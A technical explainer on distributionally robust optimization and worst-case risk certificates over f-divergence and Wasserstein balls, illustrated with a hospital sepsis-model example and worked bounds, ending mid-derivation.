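# Distributionally robust optimization and how much distribution shift it can certify

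## What it means to certify a model over a ball of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for making decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are uncertain. An analyst writes down a set of candidate probability distributions, rather than a single estimate, and looks for the decision with the best worst-case result across the set. The method grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine-learning researchers use it to train models that must work under conditions unlike those in their data, and to prove limits on how badly a trained model can perform under such conditions.

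### Risk and distribution shift

A probability distribution gives a probability to every situation a system might meet. For a hospital's warning system, a situation $Z$ is one admission: the patient's record, together with whether the patient went on to develop the illness. The loss $\ell(\theta, Z)$ measures how badly a model with settings $\theta$ does in that situation, say 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss,

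$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, Z)],$$

which for this choice of loss is simply the error rate.

Developers never see $P$. They have a sample of $n$ cases $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from it, and ordinary training (statisticians call it empirical risk minimization) picks the settings with the lowest average loss on that sample:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

A model can do worse in use than in training for two reasons. The first is overfitting, where the settings chosen in training have a low average loss partly by chance on that particular sample. More data from the source distribution $P$ reduces overfitting. The second is distribution shift, where the cases the model meets in use come from a target distribution $Q$ that differs from $P$. More data from $P$ doesn't help with distribution shift, and Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties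 of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that ordinary training offers no protection against it.

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) gives the example of a model that hundreds of US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its vendor, Epic Systems, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.) *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated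 Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, with single hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

Some of that gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This difference changes the outcome recorded in $Z$, so it moves $Q$ away from $P$ even though the patients are the same.

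The COVID-19 pandemic is a cleaner case because the patients changed while the model and the hospitals stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and Michigan switched its alerts off. Sicker patients should trigger more alerts, and the study did not measure accuracy, so it documents a large shift in the distribution but leaves the change in the model's risk unknown.

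Epic responded with a second version of the model that each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for it at four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version is also a different type of model, so tuning probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Local tuning is still the obvious remedy where it is available, because it brings $P$ closer to $Q$. DRO is for developers who can't tune locally, or can't do it in time, and must accept some distance between the two distributions.

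### The minimax problem

Choose a way of measuring the distance $D$ between two distributions, and a radius $\rho$. The ball around $P$ is the set of all distributions within that distance,

$$B_\rho(P) = \{\,Q : D(Q, P) \le \rho\,\}.$$

The DRO problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in B_\rho(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of a given model, as though an opponent saw the model and then picked the most damaging distribution in the ball. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call this step "nature's subproblem" in their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The outer minimum picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk. At $\rho = 0$ the ball contains only $P$, and the problem reduces to minimizing ordinary risk. If the ball contains every distribution, the opponent puts all the probability on the single worst situation,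 and the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as often too conservative for practical use.

An invented example shows the parts at work. Suppose 90% of a hospital's admissions are routine and 10% are complex, and suppose that only this mix can change. Model A errs on 5% of routine patients and 30% of complex ones. Model B errs on 8% and 14%. Under $P$ their risks are

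- A: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%
- B: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 14% = 8.6%

so ordinary training prefers A. Now let the distance be the change in the share of complex patients, and set $\rho = 0.1$. The worst distribution in the ball has 20% complex patients, and the worst-case risks are

- A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10.0%
- B: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 14% = 9.2%

so DRO prefers B. The order flips where 5 + 25*s* = 8 + 6*s*, with *s* the share of complex patients, which gives *s* = 3/19, or about 0.158. For any radius below about 0.058, then, DRO still picks A.

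In training, the theory is used to choose between A and B. A hospital that already owns A instead needs to know how high A's risk can get, which requires only the inner maximum with $\theta$ held fixed. A certificate is a proved upper bound on this worst-case risk. The hospital can certify A at 10% for $\rho = 0.1$ without retraining it or knowing how the vendor trained it.

Training and certification tolerate different kinds of error. Someone training a model can search for the worst $Q$, find one that is bad but not the worst, and still get a useful signal for improving the model. But that search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The standard way to get one is duality, which rewrites the maximum over infinitely many distributions as a minimum over a few numbers. Any admissible choice of those numbers gives a valid upper bound, even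 if it isn't the tightest one.

### A certificate is a conditional

In words, a certificate for a finished model reads: *if* $Q$ is within $\rho$ of $P$, *then* the model's risk under $Q$ is at most $C$. In symbols,

$$D(Q, P) \le \rho \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)] \le C.$$

Once the model and the loss are settled, $C$ depends on three inputs, and a person has to choose each of them.

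The ball should be centred on $P$, but $P$ is unknown. The analyst instead centres it on the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ sampled cases, and has to allow for the difference between the two.

The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. In the invented hospital, the distance measured only changes in the mix of patients, so it would not measure the arrival of a new disease. This matters for the real sepsis model because Wong and colleagues remark in the COVID-19 study that many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, and the new patients had a virus. Under other distances, novelty counts as an extreme change. For example, under the KL divergence, which Namkoong and colleagues use, $Q$ is infinitely far from $P$ if it gives any probability to something impossible under $P$.

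A larger radius makes the certificate's condition easier to satisfy, because the ball contains more distributions, but it also weakens the guarantee. For model A the worst-case error rate is 7.5% + 25% × $\rho$, which is 10% at $\rho = 0.1$, 15% at $\rho = 0.3$, and 30% at $\rho = 0.9$, where every patient is complex.

The proof derives $C$ from these inputs, and no step of it concerns the $Q$ on which the model will actually be used. If complex patients turn out to be 40% of admissions, model A errs on 15% of patients. The certificate of 10% at $\rho = 0.1$ is still a true theorem, but its condition has failed, so it gives the hospital no guarantee. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) describes the same failure for a retailer's demand forecasts, where the true distribution can fall outside the chosen set because the retailer estimated the set badly or because demand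 has changed since.

Under some assumptions, the guarantee weakens gradually outside the ball. For models trained with a Wasserstein ball, and losses that cannot change too fast as the situation changes, Li and colleagues bound the extra loss from a $Q$ outside the ball by a term proportional to its distance from the ball. Someone still has to find out that distance. They also note that with no information about the shift beyond the training sample, nobody can learn reliably under arbitrary unknown shifts. Evidence about where $Q$ lies relative to the ball has to come from outside the theorem, for example from a record of past shifts or data on the new setting.

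The guarantee is still useful even though it is conditional. It covers every distribution in the ball, including ones nobody thought to test, and the certifier can prove it without outcomes from the new setting. It also replaces the vague worry that a model may not perform well elsewhere with a narrower question, whether $Q$ is within $\rho$ of $P$, which people can at least argue about with evidence.

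### How the ball came to have a radius

In the mid-twentieth century, Abraham Wald's maximin model judged decisions by their worst case, choosing the option whose worst outcome was best. Herbert Scarf extended this idea to probability distributions in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), in which a merchant must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose the mean and variance are both 50 and the merchant orders 50 units. Expected shortage and expected surplus are then equal, so the expected shortage is half the average distance of demand from 50. That average distance can't exceed the standard deviation, about 7.1, so the expected shortage is at most about 3.5 units. This bound is a certificate over a set of distributions, because it holds for every distribution with that mean and variance. The distribution that reaches it is an odd one in which demand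 is either about 43 or about 57, with equal chances. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) recounts that the worst case in Scarf's model is always a two-point distribution like this, and that it can change with the size of the order.

Later researchers extended Scarf's approach to other sets defined by moments, which are summary figures such as means and variances. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include implausible distributions that ample data could rule out. Aharon Ben-Tal and co-workers in 2013, and Zizhuo Wang, Peter Glynn and Yinyu Ye in 2016, instead used all the distributions in a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, usually the sample itself. Some neighbourhoods are defined by f-divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to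 the same events. Others are defined by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike Scarf's set, both kinds of neighbourhood have a size that the analyst can increase or reduce to zero.

There are two views of what the radius $\rho$ is for. On the first, it allows for the error in using a sample to approximate $P$, so it should shrink towards zero as $n$ grows and the error falls. Most existing theory takes this view, and Li and colleagues object that it makes DRO a remedy for overfitting rather than a way to handle substantial shifts. With unlimited records from Epic's original sites, the radius would vanish, and the certificate would cover no hospital whose patients differed from theirs. On the second view, the radius must span the distance from $P$ to $Q$, which more data from $P$ cannot reduce.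 Somebody must then say in advance how large a shift is plausible, and Namkoong and colleagues count that choice among the biggest difficulties in using such methods. For the invented hospital, a statistician with a very large sample might set $\rho$ at 0.01 and buy model A, while a colleague with the same records who expects complex admissions to double would set it at 0.1 and buy model B.

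## Worst-case risk over f-divergence balls

An f-divergence measures how heavily an analyst must reweight the situations in the source distribution $P$ to turn it into the target distribution $Q$. In the invented hospital, raising the share of complex patients from 10% to 20% amounts to counting each complex patient twice and each routine patient 8/9 of a time. These multipliers are the values of the likelihood ratio,

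$$L(z) = \frac{dQ}{dP}(z),$$

which is the probability (or density) that $Q$ gives a situation, divided by the probability that $P$ gives it. As long as $Q$ contains nothing that is impossible under $P$, the risk under $Q$ is a weighted average of losses under $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell], \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[L] = 1.$$

To turn the multipliers into a distance, the analyst picks a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, so that leaving a weight alone costs nothing, and averages it over $P$:

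$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)].$$

Each choice of $f$ gives a different distance.

| Distance | $f(s)$ | Divergence when the complex share doubles | $f(1000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $s\log s - s + 1$ | 0.044 | 5,909 |
| Chi-squared | $(s-1)^2$ | 0.111 | 998,001 |
| Hellinger, squared | $\tfrac12(\sqrt{s}-1)^2$ | 0.010 | 469 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert s-1\rvert$ | 0.100 | 500 |

The chi-squared entry for the hospital, for example, is 0.9 × (8/9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (2 − 1)² = 0.111. KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and the Hellinger distance itself is the square root of the figure shown, or 0.100. The last column shows how much making a situation a thousand times as common adds to each divergence. This amount is about 2,000 times as large for chi-squared as for Hellinger. Most of the differences between the balls come from differences in this amount.

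A ball of this kind includes distributions that change the mix of routine and complex patients, but also distributions that put more weight on the patients the model gets wrong within either group. Model A errs on 7.5% of patients under $P$. If only the mix can change, the worst-case error rate within a total variation radius of 0.1 is 10%. The full ball of the same radius includes a distribution that moves 10% of the probability from patients the model gets right to patients it gets wrong, so the worst-case error rate is 17.5%.

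### The dual, and the worst case under KL

For an f-divergence ball, duality replaces the choice of a multiplier for every situation with a search over two numbers. Take any $\eta$ and any $\lambda > 0$. For every $L$ that averages to 1 and has divergence at most $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[L\ell] + \eta\,(1 - \mathbb{E}_P[L]) + \lambda\,(\rho - \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]),$$

because the first added term is zero and the second is not negative. Collecting the terms in $L$ turns the right-hand side into

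$$\eta + \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\ell-\eta) - \lambda f(L)\big].$$

Nothing now ties one situation's multiplier to another's, so the analyst can pick the most damaging $L$ for each situation separately. With the conjugate function $f^*(t) = \sup_s\{st - f(s)\}$, this gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \inf_{\lambda>0,\;\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \lambda\rho + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

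Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal under mild conditions. For distances that allow distributions to include situations impossible under $P$, they add a constraint on $\eta$ and $\lambda$ that involves the largest possible loss.

For KL, $f^*(t) = e^t - 1$, and the expression to minimize is

$$\eta + \lambda\rho + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{(\ell-\eta)/\lambda}\big] - \lambda.$$

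Setting its derivative in $\eta$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{(\ell-\eta)/\lambda}] = 1$, or $\eta = \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. Substituting this back leaves a search over one number:

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda>0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

In finance, the same quantity goes by the name of entropic value at risk.

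The derivation also identifies the worst distribution. The multiplier that maximizes $L(\ell-\eta) - \lambda f(L)$ satisfies $\ell - \eta = \lambda\log L$, so

$$L^*(z) = \frac{e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

The worst $Q$ therefore tilts $P$ exponentially towards high losses, with each extra $\lambda$ of loss multiplying a situation's weight by $e$, about 2.7. A larger radius means a smaller $\lambda$ and a steeper tilt. Namkoong and colleagues solve the reverse problem, finding the nearest distribution that produces a given loss, and get the same exponential tilt. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) applies the general dual to economic agents who are unsure of their own prior beliefs, with the tilt as its benchmark case.

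### The chi-squared bound

Under chi-squared, the worst-case risk has a formula simple enough to work out by hand. Since $L - 1$ averages to zero under $P$, subtracting a constant from the loss changes nothing, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)(\ell - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell])\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The first square root on the right is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is at most $\rho$, so

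$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The bound is exact when $L - 1$ can be proportional to the loss minus its mean while $L$ stays nonnegative. The weights under the worst $Q$ then increase linearly with the loss, a much gentler tilt than the exponential one.

Similarly, for other f-divergences, the worst-case risk over a small ball is roughly the mean plus a constant times $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, and $f$ affects only the constant, according to Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Total variation is an exception because its $f$ has a kink at 1. For KL the constant is $\sqrt{2}$, and Kuhn and colleagues show that the formula is exact at every radius if the loss is linear and $P$ is a normal distribution. For well-behaved losses and small shifts, then, switching between smooth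 divergences mostly just rescales the radius, but this does not hold for rare failures.

### A one-in-a-million failure in four balls

Suppose a system fails with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ under $P$, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk is then the highest failure probability $q$ of any distribution in the ball. The worst $Q$ needs only two multipliers on the probabilities under $P$, $q/p$ for failures and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ for everything else, because varying the multiplier within either group would increase the divergence without making failure more likely.

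**KL.** The largest $q$ solves

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho.$$

At $q$ = 0.0119, the left side is 0.0119 × 9.38 − 0.0118, or about 0.1. A radius of 0.1 nats therefore allows a failure rate of about 1.2%, and the same calculation for 1 nat gives about 9.5%. The dual gives the same result for 0.1 nats, since at $\lambda$ = 0.1064 it equals 0.0106 + 0.0013 = 0.0119. A poorly chosen $\lambda$, such as 0.2, gives 0.0200, which is looser but still a valid certificate. The small-ball formula gives a worst case of 0.045%, which is too low by a factor of more than 25.

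**Chi-squared.** The variance is $p(1-p)$, almost exactly one in a million, so a radius of 1 allows 0.000001 + √0.000001, or about 0.1%.

Total variation distance bounds the change in the probability of any event, including failure. If the failure probability is $p$ under the nominal distribution, a radius of 0.01 allows it to rise to at most $p + 0.01$, which is about 1% when $p$ is much smaller than 0.01.

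Under a **capped likelihood ratio**, the analyst assumes that no situation becomes more than, say, ten times as common. This assumption also defines an f-divergence ball, with $f$ equal to zero up to 10 and infinite above it. An event with probability $p$ of 1 in a million can then rise to $10p$, or 1 in 100,000. For losses in general, the worst case is the average loss over the worst tenth of $P$, known as conditional value at risk. The ball contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of $P$.

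The table adds a second system whose failures are a thousand times rarer.

| Ball | Worst $q$ if $p$ = 1 in a million | Worst $q$ if $p$ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| KL, 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Chi-squared, 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Total variation, 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If a developer makes failures a thousand times rarer under $P$, the bound on worst-case risk falls by the same factor only when the likelihood ratio is capped. It falls by a factor of about 30 with a chi-squared ball and by less than half with a KL ball, and it hardly changes with a total variation ball.

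Radii in different units are hard to compare, so it is fairer to size each ball by one and the same shift. Suppose the hospital wants every ball just large enough to cover a doubling of complex admissions. The first table gives the radii for KL, chi-squared and total variation, and the capped ratio needs a cap of 2. For the one-in-a-million failure, these balls allow

- total variation, 0.1: 10%
- KL, 0.044 nats: 0.58%
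- chi-squared, 0.111: 0.033%
- likelihood ratio at most 2: 2 in a million

The four balls cover the same modest change in patients, but their worst-case risks differ by a factor of 50,000. The choice of distance matters as much as the radius, and no theorem determines which distance to use. Capping the likelihood ratio at 2 or 10 is reasonable if the shift is a change in the mix of ordinary cases, but not if someone is looking for failures. An attacker who finds one input that breaks the system can submit it repeatedly, and the likelihood ratio on that input may be a million. A KL ball that covers this attacker needs a radius of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, at which the certificate is vacuous.

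The direction of the divergence also matters. Kuhn and colleagues also describe the likelihood ball, which bounds $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. With $p$ this small, the likelihood ball's constraint is very nearly $-\ln(1-q) \le \rho$, so a radius of 0.1 nats allows $q$ to reach about 9.5%, eight times the maximum under the usual KL ball of the same radius.

### Situations that are impossible under the source distribution

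The shifts considered so far reweight $P$, and reweighting cannot give positive probability to an event that has zero probability under $P$. A distribution $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every event with zero probability under $P$ also has zero probability under $Q$. Some divergences are infinite whenever this condition fails, while others can stay finite.

Which of these happens depends on how fast $f$ grows. Suppose a situation has probability $a$ under $Q$ and $\delta$ under $P$. It contributes $\delta f(a/\delta)$ to the divergence, which equals $a f(s)/s$ with $s = a/\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, $s$ goes to infinity. For KL, $f(s)/s$ grows like $\log s$, and for chi-squared it grows like $s$, so both divergences become infinite for any $a > 0$. For total variation and squared Hellinger, $f(s)/s$ tends to ½, so the situation adds only $a/2$.

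In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022), Weber, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4, coloured green, from 5 to 9, coloured red. They swapped the colours in the test images, so that none could have come from the training distribution, and then mixed original and swapped images in varying proportions. If the share of original images is $\gamma$, the mixture lies at Hellinger distance $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{\gamma}}$ from the training distribution. With 1% of swapped images, the Hellinger distance is 0.071 and the total variation distance is 0.01, but the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, as they are for any nonzero share of swapped images.

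A KL or chi-squared certificate of any finite radius therefore gives no guarantee once the target distribution includes something outside the support of $P$, such as a new disease or, for an AI system, a new tool. Total variation and Hellinger certificates can cover such cases, but only by allowing for the highest possible loss in them. Kuhn and colleagues show that the exact worst case for total variation moves a share $\rho$ of the probability from the situations with the lowest losses to the situation with the highest loss anywhere, even if it is outside the support of $P$. The worst-case risk is therefore unbounded when the loss is unbounded.

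Kuhn and colleagues also point out that much of the literature uses a restricted total variation ball, which contains only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. The worst-case risk over this ball depends on the highest loss that can occur under $P$, which can be much lower than the highest loss overall. Two certificates can therefore both be labeled "total variation, radius 0.01" when only one of them covers outcomes that cannot occur under $P$.

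The same problem arises when an analyst centres the ball on a sample. Suppose a tester runs the system with the one-in-a-million failure rate on 10,000 cases. The chance of seeing no failures is about 99%. If there are none, the computed worst-case failure rate is 0% at every radius, because a KL or chi-squared ball around those cases contains only reweightings of them. Liu and colleagues note that if $P$ is continuous, an f-divergence ball around the sample contains $P$ only if it contains every distribution. Their remedy is a smoothed KL divergence, which combines KL with a distance that lets probability move a short way between neighbouring situations.

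### A certificate from the mean and variance

Weber and colleagues built the best-known certificate of this family for large neural networks. It uses the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz},$$

where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the densities of the two distributions. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no situation in common. The certificate treats the model as a black box. It needs a loss between 0 and some maximum $M$, together with the mean and variance of that loss under $P$, and it needs no access to the model's weights or gradients.

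The proof borrows a technique from quantum chemistry and treats distributions as vectors.

1. Represent each distribution by the square root of its density. The results, $\psi_P$ and $\psi_Q$, are vectors of length 1, and their inner product is $1 - H^2(P,Q)$.
2. Multiply $\psi_P$ by the loss to get a third vector, $\ell\psi_P$. Its inner product with $\psi_P$ is the mean loss under $P$, and its inner product with itself is the mean squared loss.
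3. Arrange all the inner products among the three vectors in a 3 × 3 table, called a Gram matrix. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative. Once the Hellinger distance is given, the only unknown entry is the inner product of $\psi_Q$ with $\ell\psi_P$, and the determinant is a quadratic in it, so the unknown must lie between the two roots.
4. Cauchy–Schwarz turns the lower root into a lower bound on the mean loss under $Q$. Applying the same argument to $M - \ell$ gives an upper bound.

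The resulting theorem states that, for every $Q$ within Hellinger distance $\rho$ of $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + 2C_\rho\sqrt{V} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \frac{V}{M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}\right],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the loss under $P$ and $C_\rho = \sqrt{\rho^2(1-\rho^2)^2(2-\rho^2)}$. The theorem holds only for radii that satisfy

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \left[1 + \frac{(M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell])^2}{V}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

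The middle term resembles the chi-squared bound. The last term, which contains $M$, accounts for novel situations and dominates when failures are rare. For the one-in-a-million system and a radius of 0.1, the certificate is 2.02%, of which 1.99 points come from the last term. For a model that never errs under $P$, the whole bound at the distance of the coloured-digit mixture equals $1-\gamma$, the share of swapped images, so the bound in effect counts every novel case as an error. Weber and colleagues found their certificate quite tight in that experiment, which makes sense because their classifier had learned to classify by colour and failed on the swapped images.

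The ball stays centred on the unknown $P$, which avoids the problem of centring it on a finite sample. The sample serves only to estimate the mean and variance, with a margin for error on each. In the experiments, which include image classifiers at the scale of ImageNet, the certificates hold with 99% probability.

For error rates, the theorem has a compact form that also shows how much room it leaves for improvement. Write the error rate under $P$ as $\sin^2\alpha$ and the radius as $1-\rho^2 = \cos\theta$. The bound then simplifies to

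$$\sin^2(\alpha + \theta).$$

For model A, $\alpha$ is 15.9°. A radius of 0.1 gives $\theta$ = 8.1°, so the certificate is sin²(24.0°), or 16.5%. Solving the two-multiplier problem from the one-in-a-million example with the Hellinger distance gives the same expression, so some distribution in the ball reaches this error rate. No method can therefore certify a lower figure without more information about the model or the shift. For losses with more than two values, the certificate may be loose, because the theorem uses only the mean and variance of the losses, while the dual uses their whole distribution.

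Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, object that the cap on the radius limits the theorem to small shifts, but a larger radius would not give a useful certificate. At the cap, $\alpha + \theta$ reaches 90° and the certified error rate is 100%; for other losses, the bound there is exactly $M$. In practice, the certificate is limited by how fast it rises with the radius. For model A, the certified error rate passes 50% at a radius of 0.36, well below the cap of 0.85.

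One option is to use information about the model's internals instead of treating it as a black box. Termehchi and colleagues fit a linear approximation to the internal dynamics of a recurrent network (which processes sequences one step at a time), treat the shift as a disturbance added to the inputs, and compute how much the worst disturbance can change the output. From this they derive a bound on the gap between the network's average loss on its training sample and its expected loss after the shift, though the bound is only as reliable as the linear approximation. They also use the analysis to modify a trained network, without retraining it, so that input shifts do less damage.

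Another option is to restrict the shifts. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is too cautious when only the mix of classes can change, because the ball still contains every other kind of shift. Their bound held in all 100,000 random changes to the class mix of two datasets, with a clear gap between it and the actual losses. In the hospital example, at the Hellinger distance of a doubling in complex patients, the theorem certifies model A at 16.6%, while an analyst who knows that only the mix changes can certify it at 10%. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) uses similar structure, applying Hellinger bounds to subgroups to certify a model's fairness. It also gives an inequality for converting between distances, $H^2 \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt2\,H$. Conversion can loosen a certificate, however. A total variation radius of 0.01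 becomes a Hellinger radius of 0.1, which raises the one-in-a-million certificate from 1% to 2%.

Other researchers have applied the theorem unchanged in new settings. For language models that retrieve documents before they answer, *C-RAG* (2024) uses it to bound the risk of bad outputs when the distribution of queries shifts.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) derives the radius by proof. An attacker tampers with the training data, and the defender adds random noise. Because the defender chooses the noise, they can calculate how large a divergence any permitted tampering can cause. A natural shift between hospitals has no chosen noise, so the radius has to come from data or judgement. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem.

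## Worst-case risk over Wasserstein balls

An f-divergence does not measure how close new data points are to those in the source distribution. Suppose a hospital records temperatures in tenths of a degree, then buys thermometers that read 0.05 degrees high and display hundredths. Every new reading ends in a 5 (37.05, 37.15), so none could have appeared in the old records. Between the old and new readings, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.05 degrees, and a sensible sepsis model should still make almost the same predictions.

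To define it, the analyst first needs a distance $d(z,z')$ between individual situations. A transport plan (or coupling) $\pi$ then states how much probability to move from each situation under $P$ to each situation under $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan,

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d(Z,Z')],$$

where $Z$ follows $P$ and $Z'$ follows $Q$. For the thermometers, moving every reading up by 0.05 gives an average of 0.05, and no plan can do better because the mean reading has to rise by that much.

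The Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability moves and how far, so moving 1% of patients by 5 degrees gives the same distance as moving all of them by 0.05 degrees. In the coloured-digit experiment, a mixture with 1% colour-swapped images is at a Wasserstein distance from the original distribution of at most 0.01 times the distance between a green digit and the same digit in red. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions with new inputs, provided those inputs are either close to old ones or rare. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prefer Wasserstein balls to f-divergences for this reason in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, though they consider f-divergences effective when the support stays fixed.

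Total variation distance is a special case of Wasserstein distance. If the analyst sets $d$ to 1 between any two different situations, the optimal transport plan moves as little probability as possible, and the two distances are equal. Anything a Wasserstein certificate offers beyond a total variation certificate therefore comes from the analyst's choice of $d$.

### A bound from the slope of the loss

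Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so that $|\ell(z)-\ell(z')| \le K\,d(z,z')$ for every pair of situations. A classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives a second formula for the Wasserstein distance:

$$W(P,Q) = \sup_{\varphi:\,\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]\big).$$

The function $\ell/K$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it is one of the candidates $\varphi$, and

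$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}{K} \le W(P,Q) \le \rho, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + K\rho.$$

The argument uses only the easy half of the theorem. Moving a case by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $Kd$, so any transport plan raises the average loss by at most $K$ times the average distance moved. If the loss never rises by more than 0.2 per degree, the new thermometers add at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the risk.

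The bound is easy to compute because the only fact it requires about the model is $K$. It can also be very loose, because $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions far from any patient's data.

### The general dual

A tighter bound uses the same device as the dual for f-divergences. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving a case from $z_0$ to $z$, which may be the distance itself or some function of it. Take any price $\gamma \ge 0$. For a plan that moves $P$ to $Q$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$,

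$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)] + \gamma\big(\rho - \mathbb{E}[c(Z,Z_0)]\big) \;=\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z) - \gamma\,c(Z,Z_0)\big],$$

where $Z_0$ is the old situation and $Z$ the new one. The last expectation can only grow if each $z_0$ moves to whichever $z$ is worst for it, so

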